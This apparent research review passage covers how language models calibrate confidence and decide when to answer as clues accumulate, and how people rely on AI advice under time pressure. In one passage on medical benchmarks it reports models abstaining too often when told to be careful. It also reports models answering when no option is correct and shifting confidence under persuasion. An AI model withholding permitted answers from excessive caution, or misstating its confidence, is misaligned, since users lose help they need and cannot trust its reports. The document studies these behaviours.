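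Three more elaborate rules treated each clue as noisy evidence and added up the evidence until the total reached a boundary, much as Wald's test does. The first measured evidence by how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The second set its boundary to earn points at the fastest rate, and the third accounted for contradictions. They averaged 7.41, 6.87 and 6.32 points, and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap with the simple rule's.

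Repeated answers were poor evidence. The accumulated agreement signal had a calibration error of 0.142, compared with 0.051 for stated confidence, because the model often chose a plausible wrong answer early and kept repeating it. For example, Das and Provath's AI confused Frodo with Bilbo. If the clues so far fit both hobbits and the model leans towards Frodo, it may answer "Frodo" all ten times it is asked. Treating these answers as independent evidence is another form of double counting.

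In 2019, Rodriguez and colleagues found that a fixed threshold worked badly because their model's probabilities were too high. The two results are compatible, since how well a threshold works depends on how accurate the probabilities are. The 2026 paper concludes that more elaborate stopping rules bring no improvement on frontier models, but it tested only GPT-4o, which was no longer a frontier model.

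### Why GPT-4o looks well calibrated in one test and badly in another

GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.051 in the ICML paper and 0.224 on GRACE. Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference. An AI that always states 85% confidence has a calibration error of 0.05 if it is right 80% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right 40% of the time. GPT-4o got barely half of the GRACE questions right even with every clue. If the ICML paper used QANTA's scoring, in which a correct answer earns at most 15 points including speed bonuses, GPT-4o's average of 9.84 means it got at least 66% of that paper's questions right.

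The prompts also differed. GRACE's prompt included similar past questions with their answers, and it required the title of a Wikipedia page and a probability, with no explanation. The ICML test gave the model no worked examples. We can't tell how much this mattered without running both prompts on the same questions.

Both papers report expected calibration error, but the result depends on which answers are included. Suppose an AI answers after every clue, and in each of 100 questions it first reaches 90% confidence six answers before the end and stays there. In 70 questions, all six answers are right. In the other 30, the first two are wrong and the last four are right. Of the 600 answers, 540 are right, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. But a player who buzzes in with the AI's answer as soon as its confidence reaches 90% is right only 70% of the time. The AI tends to keep right answers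 and replace wrong ones as more clues appear, so right answers are counted more often.

This may partly explain Das and Provath's result. They also chose their threshold on a small set of practice questions, where a quarter of buzzes were right at a threshold of 75%, three quarters at 85%, and all at 90%. On the official questions, 72.5% of buzzes were right at the 90% threshold. A threshold chosen because it happened to produce no errors in a small sample looks safer than it is.

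Other scores called "calibration" aren't comparable at all. QANTA's 2026 leaderboard for bonus questions bases its score on the gap between the confidence in each answer and the answer's correctness, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. One system answered no questions correctly and got a calibration score of 100%, presumably by stating zero confidence every time.

### Confidence over several turns

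Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, grouped answers by how much of the evidence the model had seen. Their measure, InfoECE, averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy at each stage of the conversation. The AI that was perfectly calibrated at 90% is 20 points overconfident with two clues and 10 points underconfident with four, so its InfoECE is about 13%. InfoECE can also miss errors in confidence within a stage. If half the answers at a stage have 90% confidence and are all wrong, and the other half have 10% confidence and are all right, mean confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so the measured error is zero.

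They also used Kendall's τ to measure whether confidence rose as evidence accumulated. Comparing every pair of turns, τ is the number of pairs in which confidence rose minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. If confidence goes from 40% to 70% to 60%, it rises in two pairs and falls in one, so τ is 1/3.

The study used four open models from 2024. They answered GRACE questions, an older set of tossups, and two guessing games in which the clues gradually narrowed down an object or a city. The researchers compared several ways of getting a confidence figure. Besides asking for one, they checked how often the model repeated its answer, and they looked at the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was true. Their own method asked instead whether the clues were sufficient to establish that this was the only correct answer. On GRACE, the InfoECE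 figures were as follows, with lower being better:

| Model | Stated confidence | Repeated answers | "Is it true?" | "Are the clues sufficient?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 10.6% | 50.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1% | 15.9% | 37.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.2% | 32.4% | 31.9% | 32.9% |

Agreement among repeated answers was better calibrated than stated confidence for all four models, the reverse of the ICML result with GPT-4o. The ICML paper added up agreement across clues, which may have made agreement a less reliable signal, and GPT-4o may be better at stating its confidence. Either way, a team can't assume that the best signal for one model is the best for another.

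The sufficiency question worked especially well for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, with an error of 5.3%. But a player needs to know how likely a guess is to be right, which isn't quite the same as whether the clues are sufficient. If two cities fit the clues equally well, the clues are insufficient, yet a guess has a 50% chance of being right, which may be enough to justify a buzz.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced some clues with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes, to check whether confidence depended on the evidence or just on the length of the conversation. In the city game, Qwen2.5 72B's confidence that its answer was true rose from 52% to 67% after an empty exchange, and to 81% after a real clue. The empty exchange therefore raised confidence about half as much as the real clue did. Llama 3.1 70B's sufficiency score fell from 14% to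 3% after an empty exchange. The researchers count this drop in the method's favour, but an ideal score would have stayed the same because the evidence hadn't changed.

The way clues were presented also affected the AI's confidence. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B a summary of the clues in the object game instead of the full conversation, its sufficiency score fell from 63% to 13%. Yet accuracy barely changed across the models and games. A teammate who saw only that score would have thought the AI knew much less.

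A person can also distort an AI's confidence by arguing with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then sent it messages urging it to change its answer. Its calibration error rose from 6.4% to 26.4%. Across three sets of questions, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in nearly a quarter of the conversations where its confidence rose. A small added network, trained to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, cut the calibration error after persuasion to 2.3% on the trivia questions. But a player who has argued an AI without such a network into agreement shouldn't treat its new confidence as independent support.

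### Do newer models know when to wait?

Several 2026 tests with newer models use medical cases, and most of them examine when a model answers rather than whether its stated probabilities are accurate. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), a model receives a case in pieces and can answer or wait after each one. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, though GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had much lower early-answer rates, at 5.9% and 3.7%. When the researchers withheld the diagnostic question until the end to prevent early answers, the models regained most of the lost accuracy.

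*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests more directly how answering early affects accuracy. Each case had ten candidate diagnoses, and annotations marked the earliest turn at which the evidence was sufficient to choose between them. When a model had stopped before that turn with a wrong diagnosis, the researchers showed it the evidence up to that turn. The models then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. Many of the errors therefore came from a bad stopping rule, since the models could use the missing evidence once they had it. However, a player facing a fast rival may be right to answer before the evidence is sufficient.

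Telling a model to be more careful doesn't necessarily make it better at judging when it has enough information to answer. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which tested models on psychiatric cases, this kind of prompting shifted their error from diagnosing too early to abstaining too often. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason more made its diagnoses more accurate, but it still abstained too often.

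Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five frontier models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time. Prompts that emphasised safety made this less common but did not eliminate it. The test offered no further evidence, so it measures whether a model detects that none of the options fits, and only indirectly whether it would wait for another clue.

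A model that answers too early may still give useful confidence figures. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates confidence in a diagnosis from the decision to answer, because a model can state low confidence and answer anyway if its training favours responding. A person working with such a model could ignore its decision to answer and wait until its stated confidence was high enough. They would need to know how often the model is right when it gives an early answer with 70% confidence, and the clue-by-clue evidence on this comes mainly from GPT-4o and older or smaller models.

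### When nobody relies on the model

In GRACE's matches, people played against the models and never had to decide whether to accept their answers. The multi-turn studies had no human participants, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues leave the effect on human trust to future experiments.

QANTA's leaderboard uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, as the simulated teammate. It adopted 34% of the suggestions from Das and Provath's bonus AI, which was right on 89% of question parts. It adopted 50% of the suggestions from a small system that was right on 17%, and did much worse with that system than alone. It may have adopted fewer suggestions from the stronger AI partly because it already agreed with that AI more often. But it is a doubtful substitute for a person because it adopted so many of the weak system's suggestions. Das and Provath describe the 34% as human adoption, although QANTA's manual defines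 the measure as adoption by the simulated player.

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can be overconfident on the questions where its teammate needs help. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right. Its teammate already knows 60 of the answers, and the AI is right on 57 of those. On the other 40 questions, it is right on only 23, or 58%. To detect this, researchers need to record both the AI's answer and what the person would have answered at each clue. They also need to know whether the person uses the confidence figure. In the 2025 tournaments, players seldom relied on it, so a more accurate number might have changed few of their decisions.

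## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and the timing of advice

In a laboratory, researchers can set an AI's accuracy, choose when its advice appears, and record what people would have answered without it. Neither the tournaments nor the benchmarks allow all three. But most experiments show people all the evidence at once, and so test the parts of an incremental task separately.

### Less time to answer

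In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Two medicines were correct, but one treated more of the symptoms. Participants earned 1 point for the better medicine, half a point for the other correct one and nothing for a wrong one. An AI recommended the better medicine 60% of the time, the other correct one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always copying it would earn an average of 0.70 points per alien.

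Some participants saw the recommendation at the start, and others gave their own answer first and could then change it. Half of the participants also saw two timers. One counted down the session and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, although nothing happened when it ran out. The main experiment had 316 participants, who each worked for 20 minutes. The points per minute below are the average score divided by the average time:

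| Help from the AI | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Points per minute | Copied the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | 0.46 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | 0.70 | – |
| Before own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.61 | 41% |
| Before own answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 1.08 | 59% |
| After own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.60 | 36% |
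| After own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.83 | 44% |

People who saw the AI's answer first copied its bad advice much more often when they were timed. Swaroop and colleagues call this over-reliance, though they count every copied mistake, including those the person would have made alone. These people also worked almost twice as fast when timed, and their average score barely fell. If the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible well, they used their 20 minutes better than any other group in the table.

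By that standard, they should have copied the AI even more. Someone who took ten seconds to copy each recommendation would have earned more than four points a minute. But a real clinic doesn't have an endless supply of patients, and a wrong prescription can do harm. People were encouraged to be both fast and accurate but weren't told how much accuracy to give up for speed, so the experiment can't show whether the extra copying was a mistake. Both groups had the same 20 minutes, so the timers made the time people spent more visible without making each minute more valuable.

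In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People copied bad advice 51% of the time without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the timers stayed fast after the timers were switched off, so a lower threshold may persist after the time pressure ends.

In both experiments, participants who often copied bad advice in the first half usually did so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles with timers, having to answer before seeing the advice raised the accuracy of these frequent copiers from 55% to 70%. The other participants were about as accurate either way and worked faster when they saw the advice first.

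In other experiments, time pressure reduces the evidence that people have. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their answer, with no time limit. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The unaided figures below follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report:

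| Viewing time | Right before the system's verdict | Right after it | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often after a shorter look, but they also had more wrong answers to change. If their errors were independent of the system's, they disagreed with it on about 39% of pairs after 2 seconds and 35% after 10. On that assumption, they switched in about 45% of disagreements after 2 seconds and 42% after 10, so they were only slightly more willing to defer after the shorter look.

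Participants would have done better at every viewing time if they had deferred more. They changed about 1,500 wrong answers to right ones and 138 right answers to wrong ones, but they kept roughly half of the wrong answers that the system could have corrected. Even when they were "definitely" sure, they were right only 74% of the time. Time pressure didn't significantly make them accept more of the system's errors, but Hua and colleagues included only two such errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an increase.

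Haduong and Smith (2024) found a different result with a much less accurate adviser in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly about 55% of the time on their own. They chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. They earned a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer. In one condition, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and in another, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

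People took about 20 seconds with the time limit and about 30 without it. When the AI's advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, the limit made people less likely to accept right advice and less likely to reject wrong advice. They were worse at telling right advice from wrong, which a count of how often they followed the AI would not show. The threat of losing money had mixed effects. Each person saw only eight reviews per condition, so these rates are rough.

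The effect of time pressure can also depend on the stage of the decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people had less time either to form a first answer or to revise it after seeing the AI's. Less time for the first answer didn't consistently raise reliance, while less time to revise usually lowered it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of estimates from pathology images, the average weight given to the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. We can't tell from this small increase whether the advice deserved more weight.

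Relying more on AI under time pressure is sensible when people have less evidence of their own and the AI is accurate, as in the face-matching task. Such reliance is a mistake when people rush past evidence that would have exposed bad advice and was worth the time. One solution is to give people more time when the AI is less confident. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested such a rule with 479 participants, including control groups, allowing 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. According to a summary by Swaroop and colleagues, extra time made people rely more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's prediction.

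### How much evidence people gather with an aid

All of these experiments limited the time or the evidence. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) let people decide when they had seen enough, so their task is the closest match to a tossup.

The player controls a ship on a screen with six others, one of which is hostile. The hostile ship either moves closer to the player or copies each of the player's moves to stay the same distance away. Of the other five, three head for targets of their own and two patrol in a rectangle. Each time the player moves one step up, down, left or right, every other ship moves too. About a quarter of the other ships' moves are random, so a single step is weak evidence of which ship is hostile.

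The player chooses when to stop, between five and 35 steps, and then names the hostile ship and its behaviour. From the sixth step, an automated aid highlights the ship most likely to be hostile. It counts how many of each ship's moves fit hunting or shadowing and updates its choice after every step. In simulations, its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 steps. The evidence also depends on how the player moves, so a player who happens to sail alongside a patrolling ship can make the aid highlight the wrong one.

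Patton and colleagues analysed data from 126 people, who played eight rounds without the aid, 16 with it and two more without it. With the aid, they were right 75% of the time, about 25 percentage points more than before, and took an average of 15.85 steps, compared with 20.01 without it. Someone using Wald's test with a fixed accuracy target would have gained only speed, but these players also became more accurate, perhaps because remembering the movements of six ships is so hard that waiting longer isn't enough to make up for it.

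The aid may not account for all of the reduction in steps, because the rounds came in a fixed order. In the last two rounds, after the aid was removed, people took only about 17 steps, closer to the aided average than to the original one. They may have become faster with practice, grown tired, or kept a habit of stopping early, like the people who stayed fast after the timers disappeared. But practice can't explain the higher accuracy with the aid, because accuracy fell below its starting level once the aid was removed.

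Patton and colleagues point out that people with the aid did worse than the aid, which was right 87% of the time. But the aid only had to find the ship, while people also had to name its behaviour. When they had found the ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. Someone who always copied the aid and was equally good at naming behaviours would have been right about 81% of the time, so the real shortfall is closer to 6 points than 12.

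When the aid was wrong, people still chose the ship it highlighted 71% of the time. The experiment can't show how much of this was over-reliance, because the researchers didn't record which ship people would have chosen without the aid. Some may have chosen the same ship anyway, since an innocent ship that happens to move like a hunter can lead both a person and the aid to the wrong answer. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking for a guess at the fifth step, just before the aid appeared.

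It is also unclear whether people stopped at the right time. Extra steps took only a second or two each and didn't reduce the score, and the aid was still improving when most people stopped. A player who cared only about accuracy should therefore have continued for at least 24 steps, but someone who had to complete 26 rounds for a fixed payment might reasonably stop sooner. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) does compare stopping with an optimal range. In its preliminary study, most people searched for too long, with only 44% stopping within or below that range in one sequence of information and 39% in another.

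Half of the players in the ship task also saw a sentence explaining why the aid had chosen a ship, such as how many of the ship's recent moves were consistent with shadowing. They rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the others. But they were no more accurate, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many steps they took or how often they followed the aid when it was wrong. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring when people stop.

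### Who answers first

In the ship task, everyone gathered some evidence before seeing the aid's choice. Seeing the AI's answer first might anchor people to it, while committing to their own answer first might make them reluctant to change it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and showed a red flag if its confidence was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's advice from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

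Radiologists who saw the AI first agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The difference was larger near the cut-off for a flag. Those who saw the AI first were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if the AI's confidence was just above the cut-off than if it was just below, compared with 11 points for those who answered first. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59%, so the flag itself seems to have swayed the radiologists.

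The radiologists who answered before they had access to the AI later revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. In the quizbowl bonuses, however, teams dropped nearly all of their wrong answers when both AIs agreed on a different one. Committing to an answer doesn't in itself stop people from changing it, but the radiologists were experts judging images in their own field, while many of the quizbowl teams had no confident answer to begin with.

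Neither order was clearly better for accuracy, which was 91% when the AI came first, 90% when the radiologist did, and 94% for the AI alone. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. About half of the findings the AI flagged were present, according to the majority of an earlier panel of radiologists.

On the findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, the order had the expected effect. When the AI was right, participants who saw its advice first were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that answering first helps people avoid the AI's mistakes but also makes them benefit less from its correct advice, so the better order depends on how often the AI is right.

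Answering first didn't take longer either. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individuals varied so much that Fogliato and colleagues could easily have missed a difference. In the alien experiment, the two orders also took about equally long without timers, but with timers, people who had to answer first were 14 seconds slower. The extra time may therefore be a serious disadvantage only when time is short, which is also when answering first does most to reduce copying.

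Some workplaces show a person the machine's answer first and ask them to approve it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictions are right only 18% of the time. The high agreement doesn't prove that staff defer too much, because most of the cases may be easy, low-risk ones. To tell, we would need to know what staff would have decided on their own.

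### When people can say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required participants to answer, whereas a quizbowl player can stay silent and a doctor can order another test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how having an AI available affects people's willingness to decline to answer.

In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in text online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. In some conditions, participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often they declined:

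| Experiment | People | How advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

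The AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether or not people asked for its advice. Money had a much smaller effect. In the third experiment, where people saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, money raised the rate of declining to answer by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 with it. People with money at stake also asked for advice on fewer questions (4.53 out of six instead of 5.27) and answered correctly more often (16% of the time instead of 11%).

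With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, when money was at stake, people without the AI were right on 27% of questions, declined 41% and, if both figures are shares of all questions, got the other 32% wrong. They were therefore right on about 46% of the questions they answered, which works out to an average loss of about half a cent per question. With the AI, they were right on 16%, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, an average loss of 6 cents.

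Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation, which fits their data, is that people may have kept the same threshold and believed the AI. In the second experiment, confidence on a scale up to 100 averaged 30 without the AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and someone who is 76% sure should answer under these rules. To find out whether the threshold moved, researchers would have to compare how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence with and without an AI.

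The distinction affects how to help people. Showing them the AI's record could restore some caution if they misjudge the AI, but if access to any answer lowers their threshold for answering, they might answer too readily even when they know how unreliable it is. The participants had no obvious way to tell that this AI was unusually bad at these questions, and newer models that the researchers checked were often right on all but the hardest. It was therefore not unreasonable to expect that the AI would probably know the answer, even though that expectation hurt their results here.

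Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the AI's accuracy instead. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems whose intuitive answer is wrong, and they could consult an AI. In the first experiment, access to an accurate AI raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 15. Time pressure and payments changed overall performance but did not remove this pattern. As in the film experiments, access to an AI made people more confident, even when the AI was wrong.

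### An AI that speaks only sometimes

If people struggle to judge which advice to take, the AI could give advice only where it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2023) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 people recruited online. For each of 50 criminal defendants, participants first estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of their pretrial release. Depending on their group, participants then saw an algorithm's estimate for all, some or none of the defendants, and could revise their own.

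One group saw the algorithm's estimate when a trained model predicted that it was better than theirs. The model had learned this from 6,250 earlier estimates by other people. It gave advice in 37% of cases and made the right choice about whether to advise 74% of the time. Another group got advice in randomly chosen cases, and another got it exactly when the algorithm was closer to the true outcome. No real system could do the latter, but it shows the most that better timing could achieve. The scores below are Brier scores, where lower is better:

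| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs | Brier score of final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.281 |
| In random cases | 68% | 0.245 |
| Always | 31% | 0.230 |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 74% | 0.219 |
| When it was in fact better | 72% | 0.175 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.20. Withholding advice at random did worse than constant advice, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases to advise on. But compared with constant advice, the trained model's advice changed the kind of mistakes people made. It reduced the share of low-risk defendants they rated as high-risk from 38% to 23%, and raised the share of defendants who broke the terms but were rated as low-risk from 42% to 51%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is.

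People who saw advice less often were more likely to follow it, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Within the group that got advice at random, those who happened to get it less often also tended to follow it at a higher rate (a correlation of −0.23). This suggests that frequency matters, but frequency may not explain the whole gap between 31% and 68%. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates learned to make similar ones themselves, so their remaining disagreements with it may have been too small to be worth correcting.

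Showing people advice less often can also make them more likely to follow it when it is bad. In the alien experiment, some participants got a random mix of no advice, advice before answering and advice after answering. When there was no timer and the advice came before their answer, these participants copied bad advice more often than people who always got advice before answering. With timers, Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because copying was already so common.

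Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that how people respond when an AI gives no advice depends on how expert they think they are. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time giving their own answer before the AI responded. For one group, the AI always gave advice. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the decisions. This second group had been told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random from the third to the sixth.

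Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. Among self-rated experts, the acceptance rate was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes given no advice earlier and 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI had sometimes given no advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues take this as the reason they accepted advice more often.

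The groups differed in more than silence. Each decision had two equally good options. When one group got silence, the other got a recommendation for a good option the person hadn't chosen, even if their own choice was just as good. Self-rated experts may have been reacting to this pointless contradiction. The last two decisions worked the same way, so a person who had already picked a good option lost nothing by refusing the advice. The experiment shows that silence can affect whether people accept advice, but accepting it more often here doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment.

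Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated an AI that plans when to withhold advice. Their simulated user pays less attention after redundant advice and more after a mistake. The AI never errs, and the user is always right in familiar situations but right only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. In an illustrative run, the user's accuracy was 91% when the AI planned ahead, 85% when it always gave advice, and 77% when it gave none. But when the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best plan was to advise every time. No people took part, so the figures depend on the assumption about how attention fades, which the experiments on scarcity only partly support.

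### The missing experiment

These studies vary whether advice appears, how long people have, and whether they answer before or after seeing it. Few vary how much evidence people have seen when the advice arrives. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review, distinguishes advice shown with the problem, after the person's own answer, on request, and after a delay. When the task is a fixed image or puzzle, a delay gives people more time to think about the same evidence, while in a tossup it also gives them new clues. Another review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, lists the effect of timing among the open questions for research.

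Some experiments come close to testing how the timing of advice matters as information accumulates. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compares showing advice alongside two photographs with showing it later or on request, but the photographs contain all the evidence from the start. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solving puzzles got help either by pressing a button or after a period of inactivity whose length they chose. The researchers assigned the method at random, but participants controlled when the help came. People who wait longer for help may be better at puzzles or more stubborn, so comparing early and late users wouldn't isolate the effect of timing.

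*Too Late to Prune* (2026) varies when help is available. Teams did a creative task in which they searched for ideas and then selected among them. Some had an AI assistant only during the search, some only during selection, some throughout and some never. Teams that first got the assistant during selection went back to searching for ideas. Among teams that had it throughout, 58% of the queries made during the search were for generating new options, compared with 11% of those made during selection. Late advice can therefore restart a search that was nearly over, whereas the theory of search after advice is mainly concerned with people stopping too soon. But a creative task has no stream of clues pointing to one right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a team accepted advice too early.

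The ship task has such a stream, and a small change would turn it into the missing experiment. The aid, which now always appears at the sixth step, could appear at the sixth, twelfth or eighteenth, chosen at random. Players would give their best guess and their confidence after every step, and lose a known number of points for each step they took. Researchers could then compare each player's stopping point with the best one, and see whether the aid had replaced a right answer or a wrong one.

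The experiments would also have to separate the timing of the advice from its quality, because the aid becomes more accurate with more moves. In some rounds, the aid could make its choice at the sixth step but reveal it only at the twelfth, labeled with the step at which it was made. A player who had counted the first six steps properly should give that choice the same weight at either point, though it would change fewer decisions at the twelfth because the player would have more evidence of their own. Giving early advice more weight than this would be evidence of anchoring, while giving late advice too little would mean that players were clinging to their own answers, as the radiologists may have done.

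## What response times reveal about caution towards AI

The radiologists who kept their first diagnoses may have considered the AI's advice carefully or hardly looked at it. We can't tell which from their final answers, but their response times might help, because people who want more evidence before answering usually take longer. Psychologists analyse choices and response times together using evidence-accumulation models. These models treat even a one-second judgment of a photograph as an incremental-information task, in which evidence builds up for as long as the person looks.

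### The diffusion model

The best known of these models, the diffusion model, is a continuous version of Wald's test. Suppose a person has to decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A running total rises with evidence for a fracture and falls with evidence against one, while random noise makes it wander. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, which is higher when the fracture is easy to see. The threshold is how far the total must get from the midpoint, in either direction, before the person answers. The starting point is above the midpoint if the person already expects a fracture. Non-decision time is the rest of the response time, such as the time spent taking in the image and pressing a key.

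Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for accuracy and speed. If the total starts at the midpoint, with drift rate $a$, threshold $z$ and noise $\sigma$, they reduce to

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2az/\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{z}{a}\tanh\!\left(\frac{az}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

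With all three set to 1, the person is right 88.1% of the time and decides in 0.76 seconds on average. A non-decision time of 0.30 seconds brings the mean response time to 1.06 seconds.

Now suppose that people take 90 milliseconds longer when the advice comes from an AI. Any of three changes could produce that delay:

| Change | Accuracy | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 1.06 s |
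| Threshold rises from 1 to 1.075 | 89.6% | 1.15 s |
| Drift rate falls from 1 to 0.74 | 81.5% | 1.15 s |
| Non-decision time rises by 0.09 s | 88.1% | 1.15 s |

The average response time is the same in all three cases, but accuracy differs. Researchers therefore look for the parameter values that best reproduce the choices and the whole spread of response times.

The spread of response times is especially useful for detecting a shift in the starting point. If advice is right about 65% of the time, an ideal person would move the starting point 0.3 towards the recommended answer. When the advice is wrong, they would follow it 23% of the time. These mistakes would take 0.57 seconds on average and correct answers 0.92 seconds, because the total starts further from the right answer. If the advice instead raised or lowered the drift rate by 0.4, the person would follow wrong advice about as often,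 but mistakes and correct answers would both take 0.90 seconds on average.

### A separate total for each answer

The linear ballistic accumulator keeps a separate total for each possible answer, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. On each trial, each total starts at a random point and rises at a constant, randomly drawn rate. Responses therefore vary because the starting points and rates change between trials, whereas the basic diffusion model adds noise within each trial. If both totals are 3 units below their thresholds, and "fracture" rises at 4 units per second while "no fracture" rises at 2, the person answers "fracture" after 0.75 seconds plus non-decision time.

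In the diffusion model, evidence for one answer always counts equally against the other. With separate totals, advice can speed up the recommended answer, slow down the other one, or do both. The main accounts of how advice affects people then predict different results, compared with having no advice:

| What the advice changes | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
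| Starting point moves towards the recommended answer | Faster and more accurate | More mistakes, many of them quick |
| Evidence for the recommended answer builds faster | Faster and more accurate | More mistakes |
| Evidence for the other answer builds more slowly | More accurate, but not much faster | More mistakes, and slower correct answers |
| Both thresholds rise | Slower and more accurate | Slower and more accurate |

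*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) favours the first account. It proposes that people accustomed to fluent AI answers start close to the threshold for accepting them, and that an interface that makes people confront contradictions would move their starting point back to neutral.

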